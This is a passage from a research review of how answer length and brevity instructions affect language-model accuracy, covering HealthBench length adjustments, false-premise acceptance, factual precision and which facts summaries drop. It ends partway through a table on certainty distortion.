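The rate is 1.47 points per 500 characters for HealthBench Professional, 2.99 for the original HealthBench and 3.92 for HealthBench Hard. An average of 2,000 characters leaves the score unchanged, and shorter answers gain points. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a raw score of 68.2 for the model on HealthBench Professional, with an average of 3,185 characters. That is 1,185 characters over 2,000, so the deduction is 1.47 × 1,185 ÷ 500, or about 3.5 points, and the adjusted score is 64.7.

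On HealthBench Professional the adjustment doesn't change the main result, since GPT-6 Astra beats OpenAI's earlier models with or without it. On the original HealthBench it nearly turns the ranking upside down:

| Model | Average length (characters) | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
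| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |

GPT-5.1 falls from first to last. OpenAI believes the original test is close to the point where noise hides further progress, so gaps of a point or two between the newer models mean little, but a 13-point deduction is hard to dismiss as noise.

The adjustment can also change which company's model scores higher. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical model, applied OpenAI's formula to models that answered without reasoning first. Claude Opus 5 fell from 67.9 to 57.8 on HealthBench Professional, just below GPT-5.6 Sol at 59.1. GPT-5.6 Sol's average length of about 3,100 characters implies a raw score of only about 62. On HealthBench Hard, KMed-31B had the highest raw score of the three models and the lowest adjusted score.

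These reversals depend on a rate that OpenAI estimated from its own models. Claude's deduction implies that its answers average about 5,500 characters. If Claude's extra text adds more or fewer points per character than extra text from OpenAI's models, the formula deducts the wrong amount.

The formula also penalizes all text equally. A 100-character warning lowers the HealthBench Professional score by about 0.3 points, the same as 100 characters of padding. Including the warning will probably raise the score overall if the rubric rewards it, but if the rubric doesn't cover it, leaving it out gives a higher score, however useful it would have been to a doctor.

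OpenAI doesn't mention the deduction in the models' prompts, but developers know about it and can adapt. *MDIA* (2026) describes a system in which several AI agents work together to answer clinical questions. The developers told the system to aim for 2,000–3,000 characters and never exceed 4,000, and its average answer fell from 4,383 characters to 2,789.

The data in *MDIA* suggested that shortening answers much further would be a mistake. Across 525 answers, those with fewer than 2,000 characters had the worst average rubric score, 0.47 out of 1, which *MDIA* attributes to the loss of key content. Answers of 2,000–3,000 characters averaged 0.68, and those of 4,000–5,000 averaged 0.71. However, the short and long answers responded to different questions, which may explain some of the gap.

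## Does asking for a short answer make it less accurate?

The evidence seems to conflict. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) found that instructions to be concise made 11 of 17 models worse at resisting misinformation. But *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o got a larger share of facts right in shorter biographies. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) found that asking for brief answers raised large models' accuracy by 26.3 percentage points on a set of problems.

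The three studies conflict mostly because they gave the models different tasks. A model that rejects a false claim has to add something the user didn't ask for. A model writing a short biography can stick to the facts it is most likely to get right, and a model solving a sum has to produce only one correct answer.

### Questions that contain a false claim

Phare is a benchmark from Giskard, a company that sells tests of AI systems. Its misinformation test has 876 questions in English, French and Spanish, drawn from satirical sites such as The Onion. One question asks which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National party wins the elections. There was no such plan, but one model replied that Italy would send its Carabinieri under a confidential agreement with President Macron.

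Le Jeune and colleagues either gave the models neutral instructions, such as to answer the user's questions, or told them to answer briefly, concisely or in a few words. They used four wordings of each so that the result wouldn't depend on one phrase. Three of the tested models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) then judged by majority vote whether each answer presented the satire as fact.

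Eleven of the 17 models did significantly worse with the concise prompts, by as much as 20%. They included GPT-4o and all three Claude models in the test. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and four others showed no significant difference.

The questions asked with concise prompts may have been harder than those asked with neutral ones. For most models, the results cover 446 answers to concise prompts and 430 to neutral ones, which add up to the 876 questions, so each question seems to have appeared with only one kind of prompt. Six models did about equally well on both groups, which makes a large difference in difficulty unlikely, but asking every question both ways would have ruled out any difference.

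Dora (2025), writing for Giskard, argues in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* that a correction takes words, so a model under pressure to be brief must either give a short false answer or seem unhelpful by rejecting the question. This is plausible, but Giskard didn't test it. The judges' instructions also count against it, because they accepted a reply that only said the model didn't know of the event, and such a reply can be as short as "I'm not aware of any such plan." Dora also describes the effect as a general loss of factual reliability, but Le Jeune and colleagues report it only for the satirical questions, not for the 679 ordinary factual questions in the same benchmark.

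Giskard released a second version of Phare in December 2025 and added reasoning models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) reports that reasoning models were no better than others at resisting subtle false premises, but it doesn't repeat the comparison between neutral and concise prompts.

The closest thing to a repeat on newer models is Chen, Lin and colleagues' *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026). They wrote 300 requests with a false premise, such as one to describe the features of Tesla's Model S when it launched in 2008 (it launched in 2012). They then added one instruction at a time and counted how often each model treated the false claim as fact without hedging.

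A length limit raised that share by an average of 8.9 percentage points across six models, while a general request for brevity raised it by 2.2. Under a length limit, DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 3.3% to 24.7% and Gemini 3 Flash from 1.3% to 17.7%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at zero. Some of the rise came from replies that would otherwise have accepted the claim with a hedge. If hedged acceptances are also counted, the average rise is about 7 points.

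This experiment avoids the weakness in Phare because every premise appeared under every condition. It also tests Dora's explanation that models accept false claims because they lack the space to correct them. If that is right, they should accept fewer as the limit rises. The table shows the percentage of false claims that four models accepted without a hedge. All the prompts also told the model not to add extra explanations.

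| Model | 50 words | 200 words | 1,000 words | 3,000 words | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 18.3 | 19.3 | 15.0 | 11.7 | 11.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 28.0 | 27.0 | 25.7 | 19.6 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29.3 | 23.7 | 37.0 | 39.5 | 14.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 32.7 | 29.7 | 42.0 | 42.3 | 29.7 |

GPT-5.1 and Grok did somewhat better when the requested length was much longer. Gemini and DeepSeek did worse at 3,000 words than at 50. Lack of space can't explain that, since a correction would easily fit in 3,000 words. Perhaps a stated length makes the model treat the request as a writing assignment to complete rather than question.

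Chen and colleagues found some support for this idea in a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B. They measured the probability the model assigned to the words of each false claim, once when the claim stood alone and the model corrected it, and once when other instructions surrounded the claim and the model went along with it. The two measurements were closely correlated (0.96), which suggests that the model detected the error in both cases but corrected it only when the claim stood alone. However, the surrounding instructions included a purpose, a format and a ban on extra comments as well as a length, so this result doesn't show the effect of a length limit alone.

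### Answers that list facts

Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and varied only the requested length, from 100 to 500 words. Their grading software split each biography into atomic facts and checked them against Wikipedia, then checked any unsupported ones against Google results. The software's ratings matched those of human annotators on 89% of facts.

Shorter biographies were more accurate. Their precision, the share of stated facts that were correct, was 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, precision fell from 98.1% to 96.9% as the text got longer. These drops are small, but the share of wrong facts in the biographies rose from 5.5% to 9.5%.

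The longer biographies still contained far more correct information. If the number of facts grows in proportion to length, a 500-word biography has almost five times as many correct facts as a 100-word one, and about 89% of the extra facts are correct. The short version is better when avoiding errors matters more than learning about the person.

Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations for the drop in precision. One was that early errors lead to later ones. They marked each fact as right or wrong and found that an error made the next fact only slightly more likely to be wrong (a correlation of about 0.1) and had no significant effect on the facts after that. They also planted errors in the opening sentence, for example by changing Harrison Ford's birthday from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, and let the model continue. The rest of the biography was about as accurate as before (91.2% against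 90.8%).

Another possibility was that models become less accurate as the text they have already written grows. To test this, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write about a person's early life and then 200 words about the person's career. Lengthening the first part from 100 words to about 400 hardly changed the second part's precision, which went from 92.5% to 92.3%.

The remaining explanation, called facts exhaustion, is that a model uses up its most reliable facts and then has to use less certain ones. One test compared 400-word texts about one part of a person's life with 400-word texts split between two parts. For early life and career, precision was 86.0% when each text covered one topic and 88.3% when it covered both. Precision rose by similar amounts for the other two pairs of topics. The total length was the same, so the problem seems to be how much the model has to write about each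 topic.

This is good evidence against the other two explanations, at least for GPT-4o, but it doesn't prove that the model ran out of knowledge. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o wrote a 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru that wrongly said he became Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in 2009. Its 100-word version gave the right year, saying he held the post from February 2010, which suggests that the error in the longer version wasn't due to a lack of knowledge.

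Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, found the same inconsistency on a larger scale. They asked 16 small open models 3,000 factual questions, first one at a time with a one-sentence limit and then in groups of five. Almost all the models were more accurate when asked one question at a time. Facts exhaustion can't easily explain this, because the models couldn't choose easier facts for the short answers. Handling several facts at once seems to make recall worse.

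In the grouped answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact to 30.1% for the fifth. Part of that drop may be due to the order of the questions, since another model wrote them from Wikipedia articles and may have started with the better-known facts.

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also found that after three wrong answers in a row, the chance of a correct one was 24%, compared with 45% when no error came just before. They interpret this as errors causing more errors, which seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues. But half of the topics came from Wikipedia's least-viewed pages, and a model that knows nothing about a topic will get several questions about it wrong without one mistake causing the next. Planting an error is a better test of cause, and doing so had almost no effect. Small models may still be more prone to such chains than GPT-4o.

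Some reported effects of length are much larger but harder to interpret. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) reports that a prompt asking for about 256 tokens cut the hallucination rate from 83.6% to 12.3% in one model and from 72.8% to 14.8% in another. The prompt also asked for a particular structure, so length may not explain the whole drop. If the rate counts answers with at least one error, shorter answers would also score better simply because they contain fewer claims.

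### Problems with one right answer

Hakim tested 31 models on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks covering school mathematics, science, common sense and reading. On 115 of the problems (7.7%), small models did better on average than large ones. Hakim suspected that writing at length led the large models away from the right answer, and tested this by giving those 115 problems to three small and four large models with different instructions.

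With no length limit, the large models got 40.2% of questions right and the small ones 84.4%. When Hakim asked for brief answers (under 50 words for mathematics and 10 for reading questions), the large models rose to 66.5% and the small ones fell to 81.3%. The large models' median output fell from 197 tokens to 78. Telling the models to give only the answer narrowed the gap between the two groups further, from 14.8 points to 7.8, but accuracy fell in both, and Hakim concludes that some working is useful.

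Hakim chose these problems because large models had failed them, so those models had more room to improve than to get worse. The small models started at 84.4%, so they had more room to get worse. Running the same prompt again would have changed nothing, because the models always chose their most likely next token. But a new prompt that had nothing to do with length might also have helped the large models, and Hakim didn't try one.

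Hakim also tested the brief prompts only on these 115 problems. A gain of 26.3 points there means about 30 more correct answers for each large model, or 2 points across the full set of 1,485. If brevity lowered the large models' accuracy on the remaining problems by just 2.2 points, the whole gain would disappear. The full set includes 715 problems on which large models beat small ones, and some of those may well need a longer answer.

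Hakim chose the four large models partly because they tended to overthink, and so describes the 67% reduction in the gap as an upper bound. Two of them, with 32 billion and 67 billion parameters, were smaller than the study's 70-billion threshold for a large model.

The evidence is even weaker for the title's claim that brevity reverses the ranking of large and small models. The reversal happened on two of the five benchmarks, GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU-STEM (science and technology), which contributed only 13 and 11 problems.

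Still, some direct evidence suggests that extra words can make an answer worse. Hakim read 100 of the large models' failures and blamed long, faulty reasoning for between 41% and 82% of them, depending on the benchmark. The large models also wrote about 59% more text than the small ones on these problems without taking more explicit steps. So brevity probably helps some models on some simple problems, but 26 points is not an estimate of its effect on a typical question.

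These models reasoned in the answer itself, so a limit on the answer also limited the reasoning. Many newer models reason before they answer, so a short answer may follow a lot of reasoning. More reasoning doesn't guarantee correct facts, though. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that it was not yet effective for questions that depend on knowledge.

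### Answers that rest on a passage

A length limit didn't help large models catch up with small ones on BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about a passage. On the 34 problems selected from it, small models led by 23.5 points without a limit and 24.3 with one. Hakim suggests that shortening the answer does harm because a model needs space to connect information from different sentences.

That may be right, but the evidence is weak. A change of 0.8 points on 34 questions is too small to mean much, and a gap can stay the same while both groups improve or both get worse. The limit was also much tighter than for mathematics (10 words instead of 50). And in Hakim's review of failures, BoolQ had the highest share of overlong reasoning (82%), which is odd if the extra words were useful there.

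In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, one-sentence answers had lower precision than answers with no length instruction, but detailed answers did much worse than either. This suggests that asking for detail lowers precision more than asking for brevity does.

Long summaries also contain more errors near the end. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, had four models summarise documents of up to about 8,000 tokens. They divided each summary into five equal parts, and a separate model scored how well the source supported the facts in each part, from 0 to 1. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote long summaries of the longest Wikipedia articles, the five parts scored, in order, 0.76, 0.70, 0.72, 0.69 and 0.61.

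Llama showed the same pattern with scientific papers and government reports. Mistral 7B was the exception among the four models, as its long summaries were often least faithful at the start. Human-written summaries of news articles became less faithful in the middle and then recovered, so the decline doesn't simply reflect how people summarise.

Yang and colleagues suspect that as a model writes, it pays more attention to its own earlier text and less to the source. They found this shift in Llama but not in Mistral. That fits their explanation, but a comparison of two models isn't enough to establish it. When they had Llama summarise a document in pieces and then merge the results, the score for the last fifth rose from 0.64 to 0.75.

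This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that earlier text did no harm to GPT-4o's biographies, because a model writing a biography from memory has no source to lose track of. A shorter summary should therefore be more faithful on average, but a length limit won't remove the drop in faithfulness at the end. In three of the four models, even summaries of 100–200 words were usually least faithful there.

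### When to ask for a short answer

If a question may contain a false claim, it is safer not to set a length limit. Each of the four models that Chen and colleagues tested with different limits accepted at least as many false claims with a limit as without one. If a limit is unavoidable, it would make sense to say that a correction may exceed it.

For a list of facts, a short answer is better when an error would do more harm than an omission. Asking several separate questions may be better still, because the small models recalled facts much more reliably one at a time. For a self-contained problem, a limit is useful only if the model tends to ramble, and it needs to leave room for the working, as Hakim's 50-word limit does. For a question about a passage, the safest request is for the answer and its support in the text, with neither a ten-word cap nor an invitation to elaborate.

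A user can make these choices one question at a time, but a company that puts "be concise" in its system prompt applies it to every question, including those from users who don't know they have a fact wrong. The company should test the instruction on questions with false premises as well as ordinary ones, because an improvement on one kind could hide a loss on the other.

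## Which facts does a model leave out first?

When space is short, models tend to keep results and leave out the facts needed to interpret them. The most direct evidence comes from finance, where Lee and colleagues had a model condense company reports, then tested whether each summary still supported the same investment decision.

### Company reports in twenty bullets

The documents were 300 sections from quarterly filings, in which managers discuss the results, and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers talk to investors. They came from companies in the S&P 100, an index of large American firms, and covered three quarters of fiscal 2025. GPT-5.4 mini had to summarize each document in exactly 20 bullets, each giving one of the most material facts. The summaries were about 4% as long as their sources.

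A second model then judged the company, once from the full document and once from the summary. It estimated the chances that the shares would lose more than 5% over the next quarter, gain more than 5%, or land in between. Lee and colleagues averaged three readings of each text and took the likeliest outcome as the decision. A decision flip is a case where the summary leads to a different decision from the source:

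> flip rate = documents whose decision changes ÷ all documents

Suppose a full filing implies a 30% chance of a gain, 50% of a neutral outcome and 20% of a loss, while its summary implies 50%, 40% and 10%. Even if every bullet in the summary is true, a decision based on the most likely outcome changes from neutral to positive.

Some flips would happen even without a summary, because a model doesn't always give the same answer when it rereads a text. Lee and colleagues measured this by having the model judge the full source again. The table averages results from two decision models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5.

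| What the decision model read | Flips, filings | Flips, earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| The full source again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| A 20-bullet summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| The source after LongLLMLingua deleted tokens | 43.0% | 40.8% |
| The source after LLMLingua deleted tokens | 49.8% | 59.7% |

Summaries of filings changed the decision model's answer more than four times as often as rereading did. An earnings call from the defence company Lockheed Martin shows how this can happen. Managers described Golden Dome, a planned American missile shield, as an opportunity too fluid to put a figure on, and they warned that older programmes might still cause problems. The prompt asked for caveats that affected the interpretation, but GPT-5.4 mini wrote that "Munitions and Golden Dome are the main new upside" and left out the warning. The decision model was neutral after reading the call and positive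 after reading that summary. It stayed neutral after reading a summary by DeepSeek V4 Flash that kept both qualifications.

Models, not analysts, made the decisions, so a flip doesn't prove that a human reader would have been misled. But Lee and colleagues also tried the summaries in a commercial system that forecasts share returns. By their percentages, the correlation between forecast and actual returns was about an eighth lower with ordinary summaries than with the full disclosures. They give no margin of error for this.

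LLMLingua and LongLLMLingua use a small language model to score each token in a text, then delete the tokens that carry the least information without rewriting the rest. They kept about 4% of each source, roughly as much as the summaries did, but caused more flips. Avoiding rewriting therefore doesn't protect a text's meaning under such heavy compression. This is hardly a fair comparison of deletion and rewriting, though, because keeping one token in 25 leaves few complete sentences.

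### Results without their context

Lee and colleagues used a language model to split each source into atomic facts and sort them by role, to find out what the summaries had lost. A headline fact is a main signal about the company, such as a rise in revenue. A context fact changes how an investor should read a headline, such as the fact that the rise came from a one-off contract or was smaller than the previous year's. Boilerplate is background and procedural text.

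Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in their summaries, so a context fact was less than a third as likely to be kept as any other fact. For example, a 20-fact summary of a filing with 100 context facts and 300 others would keep about two of the context facts and 18 of the others, or roughly 2% compared with 6%.

The prompt's rule against combining facts in one bullet may be another reason. A caveat needed its own bullet, so it had to displace a result. Without that rule, a writer with the same number of words could have attached "because of a one-off contract" to the revenue figure.

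Lee and colleagues then added the omitted context facts back to the summaries that had flipped a decision. This restored the original decision in 37% of the filings. Adding boilerplate or randomly chosen facts from the same filing restored it in 16–19%.

The control matters because adding almost anything to a summary could reverse some flips. A longer summary contains more of the source, and a borderline decision may change back on another reading. Each document got the same number of facts in every version of the test, so the extra 18–21 percentage points must come from which facts were restored.

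The result is a little less surprising given that the labelling prompt defined a context fact partly by whether the decision model would read a headline differently without it. Restoring facts chosen for their effect on the decision should repair more decisions than restoring boilerplate. A harder test would have restored only the missing headline facts. The random facts probably included some of these, but Lee and colleagues didn't test them separately.

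Missing context also can't explain every flip, since 63% of the flipped decisions on filings stayed flipped after the context was restored. Summaries of the earnings calls kept most of the context but still flipped 24.9% of decisions. Restoring the missing context repaired 33% of those flips, while restoring the other facts repaired 19–27%.

Lee and colleagues attribute the milder loss in the calls to their shorter length, because 20 bullets can hold a larger share of a shorter document. That probably helps, but the summaries were 4.6% as long as the calls and 4.1% as long as the filings, which is a small difference. The way managers talk may matter too, if they tend to explain a result when they announce it.

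Another cause of flips is the choice of headlines. When four models summarised the same documents, summaries from any two of them led to the same decision only about 75% of the time on average. In a smaller test with 150 documents and budgets of 5 to 40 bullets, the decision model's probabilities moved closer to those from the source as the budget grew, but flips stayed well above the rereading rate even at 40 bullets.

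### Numbers, dates and statistics

Sorting facts by role doesn't show whether numbers disappear before conditions or exceptions, because a number can be a headline ("revenue rose 12%") or context ("after rising 20% the year before"). No study seems to count numbers, conditions and exceptions separately and compare how quickly each disappears as a summary gets shorter. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) asserts that compression discards specific values, edge cases and exceptions first, but it measures only how many facts survive overall.

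Summaries may lose dates more often than names or events. *The Sleeping Agent* (2026) tested summaries as a form of memory for conversations and found that only 3.05% of time expressions survived word for word, compared with about 5% of event mentions and 8% of names. The paper's explanation is that standard prompts don't ask for dates, and adding one sentence to the prompt recovered much of the loss. Counting exact matches probably exaggerates the gap between dates and names, though, because a model can turn "last Tuesday" into a date without losing anything, while a name usually has to stay as it is.

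A compressed text can also keep a number but lose the words that give it meaning. *Telegraph English* (2026) describes a method that rewrites documents in a compact symbolic notation, reducing them to 58.5% of their original length on average. GPT-4.1 nano answered 4,081 questions about details in the documents. It answered 187 of them (4.6%) correctly from the original text but incorrectly from the compressed text, and these errors clustered around dates, units, conditions and relations between numbers.

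In one legal document, a deadline of "no later than 30 calendar days after receipt of written notice" became "DEADLINE=30D-AFTER-NOTICE". This version would pass a check that only counts surviving numbers, because it keeps the 30, but a reader can't tell whether it means calendar days or business days. The notation also dropped "receipt", which could matter if the notice spent a week in the post.

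The closest thing to a ranking of facts by compression ratio comes from medicine. For *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues (2025) asked 13 models to summarise documents in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. One set contained 200 abstracts of randomised trials, averaging 290 words. They wrote 21 questions that summaries of such abstracts typically answer, and measured how much of each answer remained at each length.

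The focus of the study and the condition being treated appeared even in 10-word summaries, about 3% of the abstract's length. The study design and the statistical significance of the results appeared mainly in summaries of at least 100 words, about a third of the abstract's length. Only 26% of the abstracts covered side effects, but summaries of those abstracts consistently mentioned them.

Trienes and colleagues also asked three physicians and the models to rate the importance of each question from 1 to 5. The table compares those ratings with how fully the summaries answered each question, converted to the same scale.

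| Question about the trial | Priority in the summaries | Models' own rating | Physicians' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was the main outcome? | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| What was the main treatment? | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| How did the groups compare? | 3.2 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| What were the significant statistical results? | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| How did researchers select and divide the participants? | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
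| What did the study recommend? | 4.6 | 3.6 | 2.0 |

The summaries gave recommendations as much room as the main outcome, although the physicians thought readers could draw their own conclusions. They cut the statistics and the comparison between groups, both of which all three physicians had given the top rating. The pattern in the filings is roughly the same, with the result kept but the comparison needed to interpret it often left out.

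The models rated statistics 4.0 for importance when asked, so they seem able to identify them as important, but their writing did not reflect this. However, the study used models from 2023 and 2024, the strongest being GPT-4o, and a panel of only three physicians.

Experts don't want summaries to keep everything, either. For the discussion sections of astrophysics papers, five researchers gave a study's challenges and limitations an average priority of 2.6 out of 5, and one expected to leave them out of a summary. They had even lower priority in the models' summaries (1.6), but a human writer limited to 50 words might well have dropped them too.

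### Conditions on how to use a fact

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, compared conditions with ordinary facts more directly. They wrote 36 short scenarios, in settings such as scheduling, legal compliance and medical administration, in which one AI agent hands its work to another by writing a summary. Each source contained facts the next agent needed, such as a time or a decision, and conditions on their use, such as "for the coordinator only".

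A judge model scored each fact and condition as preserved (1), paraphrased (0.75), weakened (0.35) or absent (0) in the summary. Without a strict length cap, conditions averaged between 0.88 and 0.95, depending on the model. With a limit of one sentence and 25 words, their average fell to between 0.56 and 0.69, while facts stayed at 0.97 or higher. Under that limit, the three models dropped 25–39% of the conditions completely and none of the facts.

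The loss varied by type. These are the scores under the 25-word limit for the two models with a full breakdown:

| Type of content | Number of items | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts the next agent needed | 37 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Bans on disclosure ("do not include in the final report") | 24 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Limits on the audience ("for the coordinator only") | 24 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
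| Hedges ("probably") | 14 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Ownership ("Alex told me this privately") | 10 | 0.29 | 0.08 |

An outright ban survived much better than a remark that only implies one, such as "Alex told me this privately," which suggests that the next agent shouldn't repeat the information. The large gaps appeared only under pressure. In the ordinary summaries, both models scored above 0.83 on every type of condition.

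The length limit can't have forced these losses. The average source was 29 words long, so cutting four words would have brought it under the 25-word cap. Instead, GPT-5-mini cut the text to about 55% of its original length, and DeepSeek cut it to about 36%. The instruction to be very brief seems to have made the models cut far more than they needed to.

However, the comparison favours the facts. Each scenario had about one needed fact, and Wang and colleagues wrote the scenarios so that the next agent couldn't do its job without it. Any sensible summary would include that fact, so the near-perfect score doesn't show that models are good at keeping facts in general, as the results for filings and trial abstracts show.

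Still, the finding holds beyond Wang and colleagues' own scenarios. When they applied the same measure to 493 examples that other researchers had written, conditions scored lower, at 0.28 under compression. A larger flagship model scored 0.53 on the original scenarios, no better than the smaller models.

Why models drop conditions is still unclear. One explanation is that they treat conditions as background and the rest as the main content. Wang and colleagues tested this by changing the label on the conditions from "context" to "instructions" without changing the wording. Scores moved by no more than 0.07 in either direction, so the label doesn't determine whether a model keeps a condition.

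Under the 25-word limit, conditions in legal scenarios scored 0.56 with GPT-5-mini and 0.23 with DeepSeek, while those in medical scenarios scored 0.84 and 0.64. These results deserve little weight because each field had only four scenarios and eight conditions.

### Omissions in medical records

Larger studies of medical summaries confirm that omissions are common, but they don't rank the omissions by type and length. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which clinicians found 46 omissions and only five invented statements in 147 AI-written summaries of patients' charts. The paper's own software looks for sentences in a patient's record that the summary leaves out but a clinician would probably have included. Gemini 2.5 Pro summarised 25 hospital stays, and two clinicians reviewed the software's ten strongest candidates for each one. On average, 5.6 of the ten were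 clinically meaningful omissions according to at least one of the clinicians.

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, a Dutch hospital study, lists what was missing from the 20 least complete summaries that a model wrote. Ten left out the course of the illness, nine the plan for managing it and five the medication, but only one left out laboratory results. The low count for laboratory results suggests that a model doesn't always leave out numbers first. However, these counts cover only the worst 6.8% of summaries and don't account for how often each item belonged in the summary.

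Clinicians also drop details when they summarise. To train their software, Lin and colleagues had GPT-5-mini compare 2.9 million sentences from medical records with clinicians' summaries. About 6% of the sentences stated something also in the summary. Another 30% supported a claim in the summary but added a value, a time or a method that the clinician had left out. GPT-5-mini agreed only moderately with human annotators on these labels, so the figures are approximate. Still, losing a precise value seems to be a normal part of summarising, so a model should probably be compared with a careful human rather than with the full record.

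A fact's role seems to matter more than its type. Models kept times in Wang and colleagues' scenarios, where the next agent needed them, but mostly dropped them in *The Sleeping Agent*, where nobody had asked for them. Models also tend to keep a number that is the main result and are more likely to drop one that only qualifies it. The evidence is thinnest for exceptions, since none of these studies reports a separate rate for them.

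### Papers in a single sentence

Scientists who write review articles sometimes add a sentence to a reference to explain what the paper found. Lyu and Ke (2025), in *Not too long do read*, collected 35,626 of these summaries and had five open-weight models summarise the abstracts of the same papers. The scientists' summaries averaged 25 words, about 13% of the abstract's length. The models received the word count of the scientist's summary as a guide, but only Gemma 3 came close to it, with an average of 29 words. The other models averaged between 43 and 153 words, partly because they sometimes repeated themselves at great length.

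Both the scientists and the models took most of their words from the abstract's results and the fewest from its objectives. This fits the other evidence that models are most likely to keep results, and it shows that people have the same preference.

Lyu and Ke also counted named entities, which in the software they used include dates and numbers as well as names. The scientists' summaries had 5.6 per 100 words. Four of the models had fewer (3.5 to 4.9) and gpt-oss had more (6.3). The difference is tiny at similar lengths. Gemma's figures work out at about 1.3 entities per summary, compared with 1.4 for the scientists, so the lower counts are weak evidence that most models write vaguer summaries.

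The models copied more from the abstract than the scientists did. About 60–67% of the different words in the models' summaries also appeared in the abstract, compared with 54% for the scientists. Copying a whole claim might keep its qualifier, while copying only half might lose it. Lyu and Ke didn't count caveats or conditions, so we can't tell from their study which happens more often.

### When there is padding to cut

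These summaries all had dense sources, but a chatbot's ordinary reply contains a good deal of material that readers don't need. An experiment on conspiracy theories shows what happens when a model can cut that material first. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had GPT-4 try to talk American adults out of a conspiracy theory they believed. For one group, they told it to keep its replies "as short as possible while still being persuasive".

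The model wrote 52% fewer words per conversation (588 instead of 1,226) but made only 32% fewer factual claims (17.7 instead of 26.2), so claims per 100 words rose from about 2.1 to 3.0. If the model had cut claims at the same rate as words, fewer than 13 would have remained.

Much of the text that the concise replies left out was social. Another model rated the first reply in each conversation for its methods of persuasion. The concise replies scored 1.12 standard deviations lower on building rapport and finding common ground, but only 0.35 lower on facts and evidence. Asking a model to be concise can therefore remove friendly elaboration before it removes claims.

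However, the model dropped a larger share of its most specific claims than of the others. Claims about particular facts, such as the temperature that steel reached in a fire, made up 47.6% of all claims in the longer conversations and 44.5% in the concise ones. That works out to a fall from about 12.5 per conversation to 8, or 37%, while vaguer and less relevant claims fell by about 28%. These counts don't show whether the remaining claims kept their qualifiers.

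The concise conversations still reduced belief in the conspiracy theory, by an average of 13.8 points on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 10.9 points for the longer ones. Costello and colleagues' estimate of the difference ranges from 1.5 points in favour of the longer replies to 6.9 in favour of the concise ones, so there may be no real advantage either way. When they told the model to persuade people without facts or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. This suggests that the concise replies kept most of what made the conversations effective.

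It helped that the model chose how much to cut. It could halve its replies largely by being less chatty, and it stopped with nearly 18 claims left. GPT-5.4 mini, by contrast, had to cut 96% of the text of the company filings. They contained little filler, so it had to choose which facts to keep, and it usually left out the context.

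## Do hedges and limits of scope vanish because the text is shorter?

Length explains only part of the loss of hedges and limits of scope. Cutting hedges helps a model meet a word limit, since "may reduce" is a word longer than "reduces", and in Wang and colleagues' scenarios models dropped hedges far more often under a 25-word limit than in ordinary summaries. But models also strengthen and widen claims when nobody has asked them to write less, so a more generous word limit can restore only the hedges that a tight one removed.

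### Rewriting one sentence at a time

Belem and colleagues measured certainty distortion mainly in single sentences, where it is easier to tell a change in certainty from a change in content. They used 397 findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen for their uncertain wording. Five models paraphrased each scientific finding and also rewrote it as a New York Times journalist might. The models also paraphrased each X-ray sentence, and simplified it for a patient. Every prompt asked for one sentence, but none set a word limit.

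GPT-5.4 mini then compared each rewrite with its source, without being told which was which, and rated on a five-point scale which sounded more certain. A model's rating can depend on which text comes first, so Belem and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders. If the model picked a different text in each order, they counted the pair as a tie.

> certainty distortion = rewrites that sound more or less sure than their source ÷ all rewrites

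To check the judge, GPT-5.4 mini, they had 129 people rate 240 of the pairs. The raters agreed only weakly with one another (an agreement score of about 0.25 out of 1). The judge's ratings still followed the group's average more closely than a typical person's did, with a rank correlation of 0.47 against 0.34. The judge is therefore at least as good as one person at this task, and its totals are more trustworthy than its rating of any one sentence.

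The table shows the percentage of rewrites that changed the certainty of the source.

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, simplified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
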